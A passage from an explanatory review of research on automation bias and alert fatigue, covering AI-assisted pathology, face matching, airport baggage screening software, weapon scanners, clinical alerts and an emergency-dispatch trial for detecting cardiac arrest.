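The extra reliance cannot account for the whole difference in error size. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that reliance in the overturned cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65. If the expert's and the AI's initial estimates were 40 points apart, that rise would add about 3 points to the error, but the actual difference was 8.4 points. Reliance alone could produce that difference only if the estimates began about 120 points apart, which is impossible because the scale stops at 100.

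The evidence that time pressure makes automation bias more severe is weak. Some of the difference may be because the experts' own estimates were worse when they were rushed, and some may be luck. With only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, a difference this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The increase in reliance across all the images is better supported, because it is based on far more data and was statistically significant.

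Greater reliance under time pressure is not necessarily a mistake, either. The experts' unaided estimates were worse with the countdown, and people whose own evidence gets worse should give more weight to other evidence. If the two sets of errors are independent and lean neither way, the ideal weight for the AI's figure is roughly

$$w=\frac{(\text{expert's error})^2}{(\text{expert's error})^2+(\text{AI's error})^2}$$

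Suppose the AI's average error was 13.6 points, the same as the experts' without a countdown. The ideal weight on the AI's estimate would then be 0.50 without a countdown. With a countdown, the experts' error rises to 15.3 points, which raises the ideal weight to 0.56. The experiment found the same increase of 0.06, and the calculated increase would be similar if the AI were somewhat better or worse. This is only a rough check, because the experts and the AI examined the same images, so their errors were probably not fully independent. But it suggests that the hurried pathologists may have adjusted about as much as they should have.

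For the same reason, relying on the AI for about half of an estimate does not prove anchoring, although Rosbach and colleagues interpret it that way. An ideal observer would also move towards useful advice. Their better evidence is that the experts moved towards the AI, though less, even when its figure was further from the truth than their own. But the experts could not be sure which cases those were.

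### Two seconds to see a face

Shorter exposures have produced similar results. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, each participant saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

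Participants' first answers were right 65.3% of the time and their final answers 78.9%. They changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look, compared with 14.8% after 10 seconds. Their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more occasions to switch. As Hua and colleagues point out, the higher rate of switching therefore does not necessarily mean that they gave the system more weight.

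It is unclear whether a shorter look made people accept more of the system's mistakes. On trials where the system was wrong, seeing its verdict cut accuracy by 44% after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each duration, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

People switched answers much more often when they were unsure of their first one. When they called it a guess, they switched on 30% of the trials where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they were "definitely" sure, they switched on 6.7% of trials whether the system was right or wrong. These rates include trials on which the person and the system already agreed, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that people were judging how far to trust themselves and could barely tell when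 the system was wrong.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people. The guidance was right for exactly half the faces, so it had no value. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was right.

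That conclusion is doubtful, because people who can see the faces will agree more often with correct guidance even if they ignore it. Earlier participants who judged these faces without guidance were right about 67% of the time. At that rate, people ignoring the guidance would still agree with about 27 of the correct pieces and 13 of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore seems to have added about 3.5 agreements when it was right and 4 when it was wrong. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from a different group, but it gives no sign that people could tell good guidance from bad. Labelling the guidance as AI or human made no significant difference.

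None of these studies required a split-second decision, as a street stop can. Skitka's students had 10 seconds to respond to a gauge while also managing a joystick, which makes their task the closest to working conditions. Rosbach's pathologists had 10 seconds at most. Hua's participants sometimes had only 2 seconds to look but could take as long as they liked to answer. Pearson and colleagues reported no time limit. The results probably apply to a validator watching a clip from a school camera, but applying them to an officer with one second to decide is informed guesswork.

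### Saving effort or trusting too much

Psychologists have two main explanations for automation bias. One is that people follow alerts to avoid the effort of checking. The other is that they believe the machine is better than it is. The two can occur together, but they lead to different predictions about the effects of time pressure.

If people follow alerts to save effort, a deadline should make them check less, since each check takes up a larger share of their time. It should also make them accept more of the system's advice, good and bad, even if their opinion of the system stays the same. If they follow alerts because they trust the system too much, a deadline should make little difference, because having 2 seconds instead of 10 does not make a system seem more accurate. Over-reliance should then depend on what each person thinks of the system and how many of its mistakes they have noticed.

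Skitka tried to find out whether the students in her simulator had looked at the gauges and disbelieved them, or had never looked. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. They mostly went with the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges.

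This is good evidence against a general prejudice in favour of machines, but weaker evidence against excessive trust, because students who have just read that the computer is right 80% of the time have little chance to overestimate its accuracy.

In two of the scenarios, the students leaned towards action when one source called for it and the other indicated that all was well. Skitka scored their choices in the nuclear scenario from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 when the gauges indicated a shutdown. Most alerts call for action, so some of what looks like deference to a machine may be a preference for doing something. The students' preference was stronger when doing nothing could have released radiation, and doing nothing could also be dangerous for a guard facing a possible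 gunman.

Neither explanation fits the simulator results neatly. Students with the aid thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They followed it into errors despite underestimating its accuracy, which counts against excessive trust. But they also reported working just as hard as students without it and were no better at following the target with the joystick, so any effort they saved on the gauges brought no measured benefit elsewhere. Both kinds of error were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" and among those who believed it made them more accurate.

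In Pearson and colleagues' face-judgement experiment, people with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from artificial ones when the guidance supposedly came from an AI. The researchers found no such link when it supposedly came from people. In Rosbach's study, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and pathologists relied on it more when they felt confident in their AI-assisted answers. Confidence may increase reliance, or agreeing with the AI may make people more confident.

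A single trust rating can also be a poor guide to behaviour, because it doesn't separate trust in a warning aid's alerts from trust in its silence. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with an aid that tended either to miss dangers or to raise false alarms. The study made both kinds of error equally noticeable, and trust fell by similar amounts. But people were more likely to act on an alert from the aid that missed dangers, and more likely to take silence as a sign of safety from the aid that raised false alarms. This is sensible, since the first aid seldom raised false alarms and the second seldom missed dangers.

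Saving effort seems to explain better than trust why deadlines increase reliance, but trust seems to explain better why some people rely on machines more than others. Neither explanation has been properly tested at the shortest deadlines, when a person may have no opportunity to check the alert. In those cases, the cause may lie mostly outside the user. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the system's design and the organisation that runs it, as well as to the user.

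### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject advice they should take. Hua's participants knew how accurate the system was and would have been right 92.3% of the time if they had copied it on every trial, but they did not average above 80% at any viewing time. The study's figures imply that people kept about half of their wrong first answers after seeing the system's correct verdict. Rosbach and colleagues also describe their pathologists as reluctant to change their minds when the AI disagreed, whether it was right or wrong.

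In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 study, one group saw the AI's verdict only when it contradicted their own. They usually resisted automation bias, keeping a correct first answer 84% of the time, but they also kept a wrong first answer 41% of the time.

A deadline can even help by overcoming this reluctance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid alone. In other experiments that Rosbach and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on aids under time pressure. When a deadline does increase reliance, whether that helps depends on how reliable the system is, because people who stop checking will accept its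 mistakes as readily as its good advice.

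## Missed threats in security screening

Most of the experiments described so far tested whether people follow a wrong alert. Bag screeners also have to find weapons that the software did not mark, including a knife at one end of a bag when the software has marked a laptop at the other. Researchers can study failures to find these weapons, called errors of omission, unusually well in this job because they can put a known threat into an X-ray image and record whether a professional finds it.

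### Up to fifteen seconds a bag

Modern X-ray machines photograph each bag from two angles, and the newest build a three-dimensional image. According to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), the screener searches the image for guns, knives and bombs, and at many airports has 15 seconds to decide. A suspicious bag goes to a secondary search, where an officer tests it for traces of explosives or opens it.

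Two kinds of software can draw a frame on the image. Explosives detection marks only material that might be explosive. Prohibited-item detection, which is newer, recognises objects such as guns and knives. The European Commission (2023) lists the two together as one permitted way to screen items carried by people other than passengers.

Real threats are so rare that airports insert test images, which raise the share of bags that appear to hold a threat to about 2–4%. Explosives detectors that meet the standard Huegli and colleagues describe catch 75–90% of explosives but also flag 6–20% of harmless bags, so almost every alarm a screener sees is false.

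### Missing what rarely appears

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. People missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1% (recounted in Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). Psychologists call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect.

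It could mean that people get worse at telling threats from harmless objects, or that they demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two, using the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, $d'$ measures how well a person tells threats from everything else, and $c$ measures how much evidence the person requires before reporting a threat. If misses rise from 7% to 30% while $d'$ stays at 3, false alarms must fall from about 6% to 0.7%, and $c$ rises from about 0 to about 1. The searcher distinguishes threats just as well as before but requires much more evidence to report one.

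Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, they found a large rise in $c$, the reluctance to report a target, but no significant change in $d'$, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The average shift in $c$ is probably overstated, because smaller studies reported larger effects. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, which rarely happens with real bags.

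Some of this caution is reasonable. By the threshold rule for alerts, an ideal observer should demand 99 times as much evidence when the base rate drops from 50% to 1%, if the harm from each type of error stays the same. In the example above, the searcher demands only about 17 times as much. But a missed bomb does vastly more harm than an unnecessary bag search, so a screener should start from a very low threshold, and habit does little to keep it there.

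People also stop searching too early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly, including showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at and making them wait before answering. A frame drawn by software seems a promising remedy because it gives people a reason to look again at a specific place.

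### Frames that screeners overrule

Frames help most when screeners are poor at finding the threat themselves. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners at two international airports with and without explosives detection software. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well, and the software improved only their detection of bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonators that make a bomb recognizable. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially at detecting both.

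Detectors help screeners less when many of their alerts are wrong. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, gave 122 screeners detectors of varying quality. When the detector marked 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alerts were right, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alerts on hard-to-see threats.

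The same team's 2022 experiment used bombs, guns and knives hidden inside electronic devices, which conceal a bomb's telltale parts. The analysis covered 98 professional screeners in three groups. The first group saw the devices in separate trays, without software. The second saw them in separate trays with red frames from a simulated explosives detector, and the third saw them inside packed bags, also with red frames. Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The detector framed 12 of those bombs and drew 34 frames on harmless images. The screeners knew its error rates.

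| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unframed bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| False frames that screeners accepted | 13% | 8% |

When devices were in trays, screeners with the software found significantly more bombs than those without it. The first two rows combined show that screeners with the software found about 54% of bombs when devices were in trays and about 39% when devices were in bags. The detector alone would have found 75%.

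The cry-wolf effect that Huegli and colleagues describe, in which people ignore alerts after too many false ones, can explain at most part of the dismissed alerts. Both groups saw the same number of false frames, yet screeners dismissed more correct ones when the image was harder to read. Screeners also accepted correct frames far more often than false ones, so many of them were evidently looking inside the frame and failing to see a bomb. Their mistake was to treat that failure as strong evidence that there was no bomb. About one frame in four in the experiment marked a real bomb, and a chance that high is ample reason to open a bag.

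The missed bombs without frames look like typical errors of omission, and the researchers attribute them to over-reliance on the software. But screeners working without the software also missed more than 46% of the bombs, which makes this explanation less certain. The four unframed bombs may simply have been hard to detect. There was no unaided group for devices in bags, so nobody can say how much of the 82% the software caused.

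Kunar reviews earlier experiments that did include a comparison without software. Students searched mammograms for cancers, with or without boxes drawn by software. They found more cancers when a box was correctly placed than when they had no software, but missed many more when the software marked the wrong place or marked nothing. This is better evidence that a detector's failure to mark a target causes people to miss it, although the students had only brief training.

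### A frame in the wrong part of the bag

An explosives detector may mark a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested how this affects the search for the knife. They analysed results from 99 professional screeners, who each judged 534 images containing a total of 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. In every group, the detector correctly framed three-quarters of the bombs and also drew 32 wrong frames. In one group, all the wrong frames were on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags that held a gun or knife elsewhere. In a third, half were on each kind of bag.

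The share of knives that screeners missed was about 8 percentage points higher when wrong frames appeared in some of the bags that held weapons. Only half of the knives in that condition shared a bag with a wrong frame. If those bags accounted for the whole loss, each wrong frame lowered the chance of finding the knife by about 16 points. Detection fell less for guns, which are easier to recognise.

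The third group did no better with knives than the second, despite seeing half as many misplaced frames. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the second group could learn that a misplaced frame always meant a weapon somewhere else, whereas the third could not. Real checkpoints are more like the third group's condition, and threats there are much rarer than the 24% in the experiment, so the researchers expect the harm to be greater there.

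A misplaced frame may lead screeners to stop searching once they have dealt with it. But response times were about the same in all groups, so screeners may instead have spent time on the frame that they would otherwise have spent on the rest of the bag. Eye tracking could help distinguish between these explanations. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), an announcement by a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes an eye-tracking experiment with software that highlights guns and knives, but gives no results.

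Screeners detected 90–93% of bombs, a much higher rate than in the earlier experiment. Since the software framed only 75%, screeners must have found at least 60% of the unframed bombs, even if they accepted every correct frame. In 2022, screeners had found 40% of unframed bombs in trays and 18% in bags. Screeners can evidently make up for many of the software's misses when they recognise the threat themselves.

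### Before the verdict, after it, or without one

None of these experiments shows who should decide about a framed bag. Usually, the frame appears from the start and the screener can overrule it. In the 2022 experiment, when devices were in trays, searching this way took no longer than searching without frames. But with this arrangement, a frame can draw attention away from the rest of the bag, and the screener can dismiss a correct alert.

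The screener could instead give a verdict first and see the frame afterwards. Kunar tested both orders on students, who searched 1,000 mammograms per session, 10% of them containing a cancer. When students could choose whether to see the software's marks after answering, they did so for 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared from the start, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). In a second experiment, the software always showed its marks after the first answer. Students then missed fewer cancers than with marks from the start, particularly when the mark was in the wrong place, and raised no more false alarms.

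This order takes more time because it requires a second look. If a first look takes four seconds, a second look takes another four and the software frames one bag in ten, screeners would need about 10% more viewing time. Answering twice for every image, as Kunar's students did, would take even longer. Screeners who expect the software's marks might also search less of the image on the first look, as readers did in an eye-tracking study that Kunar cites. Having people look first seems promising for bag screening, but evidence from students reading mammograms can't establish that it works there.

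The third possibility is to let the machine decide, which can mean two very different things. It can send every framed bag to secondary search while the screener still examines all the images, or it can clear every unframed bag without anyone looking. The figures from the 2022 experiment give a rough idea of the difference:

| Arrangement | Bombs found, trays | Bombs found, bags | Main cost in time |
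|---|---|---|---|
| Screener sees frames and decides | 54% | 39% | No added viewing time with trays |
| Staff open every framed bag and screener checks the others | 85% | 80% | A search for every false frame |
| Staff open every framed bag and nobody checks the others | 75% | 75% | The same searches, but less viewing |
| Screener judges framed bags only | 44% | 35% | Much less viewing |

Only the first row comes from observed decisions. The others assume that screeners would behave as they did in the experiment and that opening a bag always reveals the bomb. These bombs were also exceptionally hard to see. With the easier bombs of 2025, screeners and software together found 90–93%, and clearing unframed bags would have lowered that to 75% at best.

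A direct comparison supports sending framed bags to a search. Hättenschwiler and colleagues found that detection was better when a frame automatically led to a search than when screeners judged the frames, though there were slightly more false alarms. Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every framed bag while still having screeners inspect the images. Even a misplaced frame could then help, because an officer who opens a bag to check a harmless laptop may find the knife beside it.

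The time spent searching marked bags depends mainly on false alarms. If a secondary search takes two minutes, a detector that marks 10% of harmless bags adds 20 minutes of searching per hundred harmless bags, and one that marks 5% adds 10. Huegli and colleagues expect scanners that produce three-dimensional images to bring the false alarm rate below 5%, and think airports could then search every marked bag without more staff.

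Airports and suppliers are also moving towards the arrangement in the fourth row of the table. CATSA, the Canadian screening authority, reported in *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026) that it was testing having officers review only images that trigger an alarm. Smiths Detection (2026) announced that European certification of its prohibited-item software "clears the way for alarm-only screening". CATSA expects officers to concentrate better on higher-risk images, and research on rare targets gives this some support. If 2% of bags contain a threat or a test image, and the software marks 80% of those and 5% of the rest, about a quarter of the images an officer sees will contain one. Officers might then dismiss fewer correct alerts than in the 2022 experiment, but they could not find any threats the software had failed to mark.

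### Threats the software does not recognise

If the software is better than people at finding familiar weapons but cannot recognise a new kind, the absence of an alert is evidence against a familiar weapon but not against a new one. In the 2022 experiment, the absence of a frame divided the odds of a bomb by nearly four but gave screeners no reason to think a knife was less likely. It could therefore be reasonable for them to relax the search for bombs when no frame appeared, but doing the same for knives would be distortion.

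Screeners in that experiment did not make this mistake. They knew that the explosives detector did not cover guns and knives, and the detector had no effect on how well they found those weapons. No gun or knife appeared in an image where the detector had drawn a frame. A new type of weapon may be more dangerous when the software marks guns and knives in general, because screeners could reasonably assume that it covers the new weapon too.

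Whether total misses rise depends on how common new threats are. Let $q$ be the share of threats that are new, $G$ the reduction in the miss rate for known threats and $L$ the increase for new ones. The software does more harm than good when

$$q\,L>(1-q)\,G,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

Say that unaided screeners miss 30% of both kinds. With the software they miss only 10% of known threats, so $G$ is 20 points. If they search almost as carefully as before, they might miss 38% of new threats, a loss the size of the one for knives in 2025. If they largely stop searching unframed bags, they might miss 70%. Per thousand threats, the misses are:

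| Share of threats that are new | Without software | With software, small loss | With software, large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 128 | 160 |
| 50% | 300 | 240 | 400 |
| 80% | 300 | 324 | 580 |

With the small loss, the software reduces total misses as long as fewer than 71% of threats are new. With the large loss, that limit falls to 33%. Under alarm-only screening, screeners would miss every new threat that didn't set off a frame, and the limit would be about 22% even if they accepted every correct frame.

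These shares would not stay fixed at an airport, because someone planning an attack can try to learn what the software recognises and bring something else. A detector tested on familiar weapons can therefore improve average detection while making the most carefully planned attacks easier. This is the main reason to have people look at bags the software hasn't framed, even if they rarely find anything.

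### Walk-through weapon detectors

Walk-through detectors such as the Evolv Express already work like alarm-only screening. The guard has no X-ray image to examine, so a person who sets off no alert normally walks in. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. Evolv settled the case. The complaint described a 2022 incident in which a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After the school raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

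New York police tested the scanners in subway stations in the summer of 2024. In 2,749 scans, they reported 12 knives, no guns and 118 false alarms, so about 9% of the alerts were right. The figures did not include a miss rate, because measuring one would have required searching passengers who set off no alert.

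## Alert fatigue in emergency calls and hospital triage

Alert fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alerts after many useless ones. It can only partly explain why bag screeners dismissed correct frames, because the screeners also had trouble seeing the bombs. Emergency call centres and hospitals offer a better test. Their records show which alerts were right and what staff did next, and two research teams have randomly chosen whether to show staff a machine's output while real patients waited.

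AI is also spreading in emergency call centres. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating it. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded thought centres should start by using it for routine tasks such as transcription and translation.

### What the term covers

"Alert fatigue" is a name for several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

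| Problem | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory dulling | The person stops noticing a familiar alert | Response falls with repeated exposure, even to accurate alerts, and recovers when the alert looks or sounds different |
| Overload | More alerts arrive than the person can assess | The same person responds well to the same alert in quiet periods and badly in busy ones |
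| Interruption | Dealing with alerts harms other work | Errors and delays appear in the other work, even if the person handles every alert correctly |
| Reasonable discounting | The person notices the alert but gives it little weight because it is usually wrong | Response follows the predictive value, and recovers when people learn that the alerts have become more accurate |

An ideal observer would also discount alerts that are often wrong, so reasonable discounting is not a distortion. A nurse may be right to ignore a warning that is correct once in 300 times. But people can discount alerts too much, for example by not asking about breathing when a cardiac arrest alert has a one-in-five chance of being right.

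For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One doctor called alerts "part of the furniture" and said they had probably missed notices that a patient's medication was expiring. Others glanced at an alert's title or colour and cancelled it. Some complained that alerts popped up when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose, or took too much effort to interpret. After making a mistake or changing roles, a few had broken the habit of clicking through alerts, but it tended to return.

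Hospital records can't easily separate these problems, because a doctor who hasn't taken in an alert, one who is too busy to read it and one who has read it and disagrees all click the same button. Many of the doctors in Newton's study quickly dismissed familiar alerts without feeling fatigued, because they recognised the alerts and believed they knew what to do.

People can also discount unreliable warnings too little. In an experiment described in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how accurate a warning was, but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout.

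### Why doctors override alerts

Clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013 to investigate whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because repetition dulls their response. These clinicians worked outside hospitals but used the kind of record system hospitals use. They received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

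Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Those who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, so the number of alerts in a visit seems to matter more than the number of patients seen. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which is evidence against desensitization. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

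The evidence for overload is weaker than it looks because the analysis compares different clinicians, and those who received more reminders per visit may have received less relevant ones. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians reasonably giving less weight to repeats would explain this at least as well as overload, since a doctor who has already rejected a reminder learns little from seeing it again. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what would be expected from overload.

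Many of the alerts that doctors override are technically correct. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control, distinguishes unjustified alarms from nuisance alerts, which follow the system's rules but persist after the controller has dealt with the problem. A warning about two drugs that a patient has safely taken together for years is similar, because a software test would count it as correct even though it doesn't help the doctor.

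### False alarms, misses and trust in silence

Alerts can lose influence when people stop acting on them or stop assuming that all is well without them. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. An ideal observer would base compliance on the share of alerts that are right and reliance on the share of silences that are right, so false alarms should mainly reduce compliance and misses should mainly reduce reliance.

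In an experiment by Jackson and colleagues, people monitoring drones behaved roughly this way. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones and described their results as consistent with the division. However, they also found that frequent false alarms drew people's eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, an effect the division predicts only for misses.

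In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) then ran a stronger test with 32 students. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while checking a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group had an aid that caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms. Another had an aid that never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The remaining groups had either a perfect aid or no aid.

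The misses made students trust the aid less when it was silent, but they still agreed with every alert it gave. The false alarms seemed to weaken trust in both the alerts and the silence. Students with the false-alarm aid detected failures less well than students with no aid. They were also worse with the joystick than students with the perfect aid, even before any alert had sounded, apparently because they were watching the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure.

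The false-alarm aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, so students could expect to have to check the gauge within seconds. They may have looked at it early to prepare for the next alert, rather than because they distrusted the aid when it was silent.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, describes a 2012 experiment in which sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. On every trial, they first saw a red signal for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". They responded to red about the same way whether green was right 75% or 95% of the time. But their trust in green depended on how often red was right. They used green when red was right 95% of the time, but gave it no weight when red was right only 75% of the time, even though green was then right 90% of the time. The students learned after each trial whether the signal had been right,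 so the result can't be explained simply by false alarms being easier to notice than misses.

When software misses a danger, people still respond to its alerts largely as before. False alarms can weaken both that response and people's trust that no alert means no danger. Losing some of that trust has a benefit in triage, because a nurse who doesn't believe a silent screen will keep examining patients, which takes time but catches some of those the software misses.

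### The Copenhagen trial

The cardiac arrest software at Copenhagen's dispatch centre performed as well on live calls as it had on recordings. It recognised 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues tested whether showing the software's alerts to dispatchers would close the gap.

From September 2018 to December 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls, recalculating the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. It flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. The software showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen in 2,581 of these, chosen at random, and recorded but hid the alert in the other 2,661. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The researchers used the national registry to identify the real arrests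 and, after further exclusions, compared 654 of them between the two groups.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Calls with resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

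None of the differences in recognition, time to recognition or resuscitation instructions was statistically significant. The alerts seem to have had almost no effect on timing. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who didn't see it took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared.

About 18% of the software's alerts were right, compared with 56% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. If the dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest. In the group that saw the alerts, they would have recognised the other arrests about 20 seconds sooner. According to the Heart Foundation, an Australian charity, each minute of delay in treatment is associated with a 10% decrease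 in survival, so saving 20 seconds might improve survival by about 3%.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They think more training would have helped, and call for more specific software to make the alerts more relevant. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 article, points out that the software gave no reasons for its predictions, which may have made the alerts harder to believe. Blomberg and colleagues also suggest that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and then done better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

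The alerts also had little room to improve recognition. The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, based on the gap between the software's and dispatchers' performance on recorded calls. But they could only compare calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in those calls. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 points. Across all the calls the software processed, dispatchers missed about 250 arrests, but only 54 of these were in the analysis. The result is also compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial does not show that the alerts were useless.

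This trial is weak evidence of alert fatigue, though people often cite it as an example. The whole dispatch centre received about five of the trial's alerts a day, or one for every 65 calls the software processed. At that rate, overload is unlikely, and dispatchers probably didn't become desensitised either. More plausibly, they discounted the alerts for good reason, since four in five were wrong and accepting one meant sending two vehicles. If the alerts had only prompted questions, as Blomberg and colleagues had earlier recommended, following a false alarm would have meant asking more questions rather than sending two vehicles.

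The software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same arrests on the recordings, and later work suggests why. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, describe a later analysis by Blomberg's team of the software's errors, in which 17.1% of alerts were correct. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies and found that human call-takers have much the same difficulties. The most common is recognising agonal breathing, the gasps or snores of a dying person, which callers and call-takers often mistake for normal breathing.

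Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria planned a second trial that could have settled some of this, by randomising alerts from a similar tool called AIDE. Call-takers there had historically missed more than 20% of cardiac arrests. Safer Care Victoria's *artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest* lists the state ambulance service as the lead organisation. No result appears to have followed. Ambulance Victoria's *Our research*, which covers the year to June 2025, does not mention AIDE in its highlights. Lee and colleagues searched six databases up to August 2026 and found only two randomised trials of AI in emergency medical dispatch, the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish one.

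### Choosing between waiting patients

The Swedish trial had a more encouraging result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied dispatch decisions made when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient it rated most at risk, in red if its confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose someone else.

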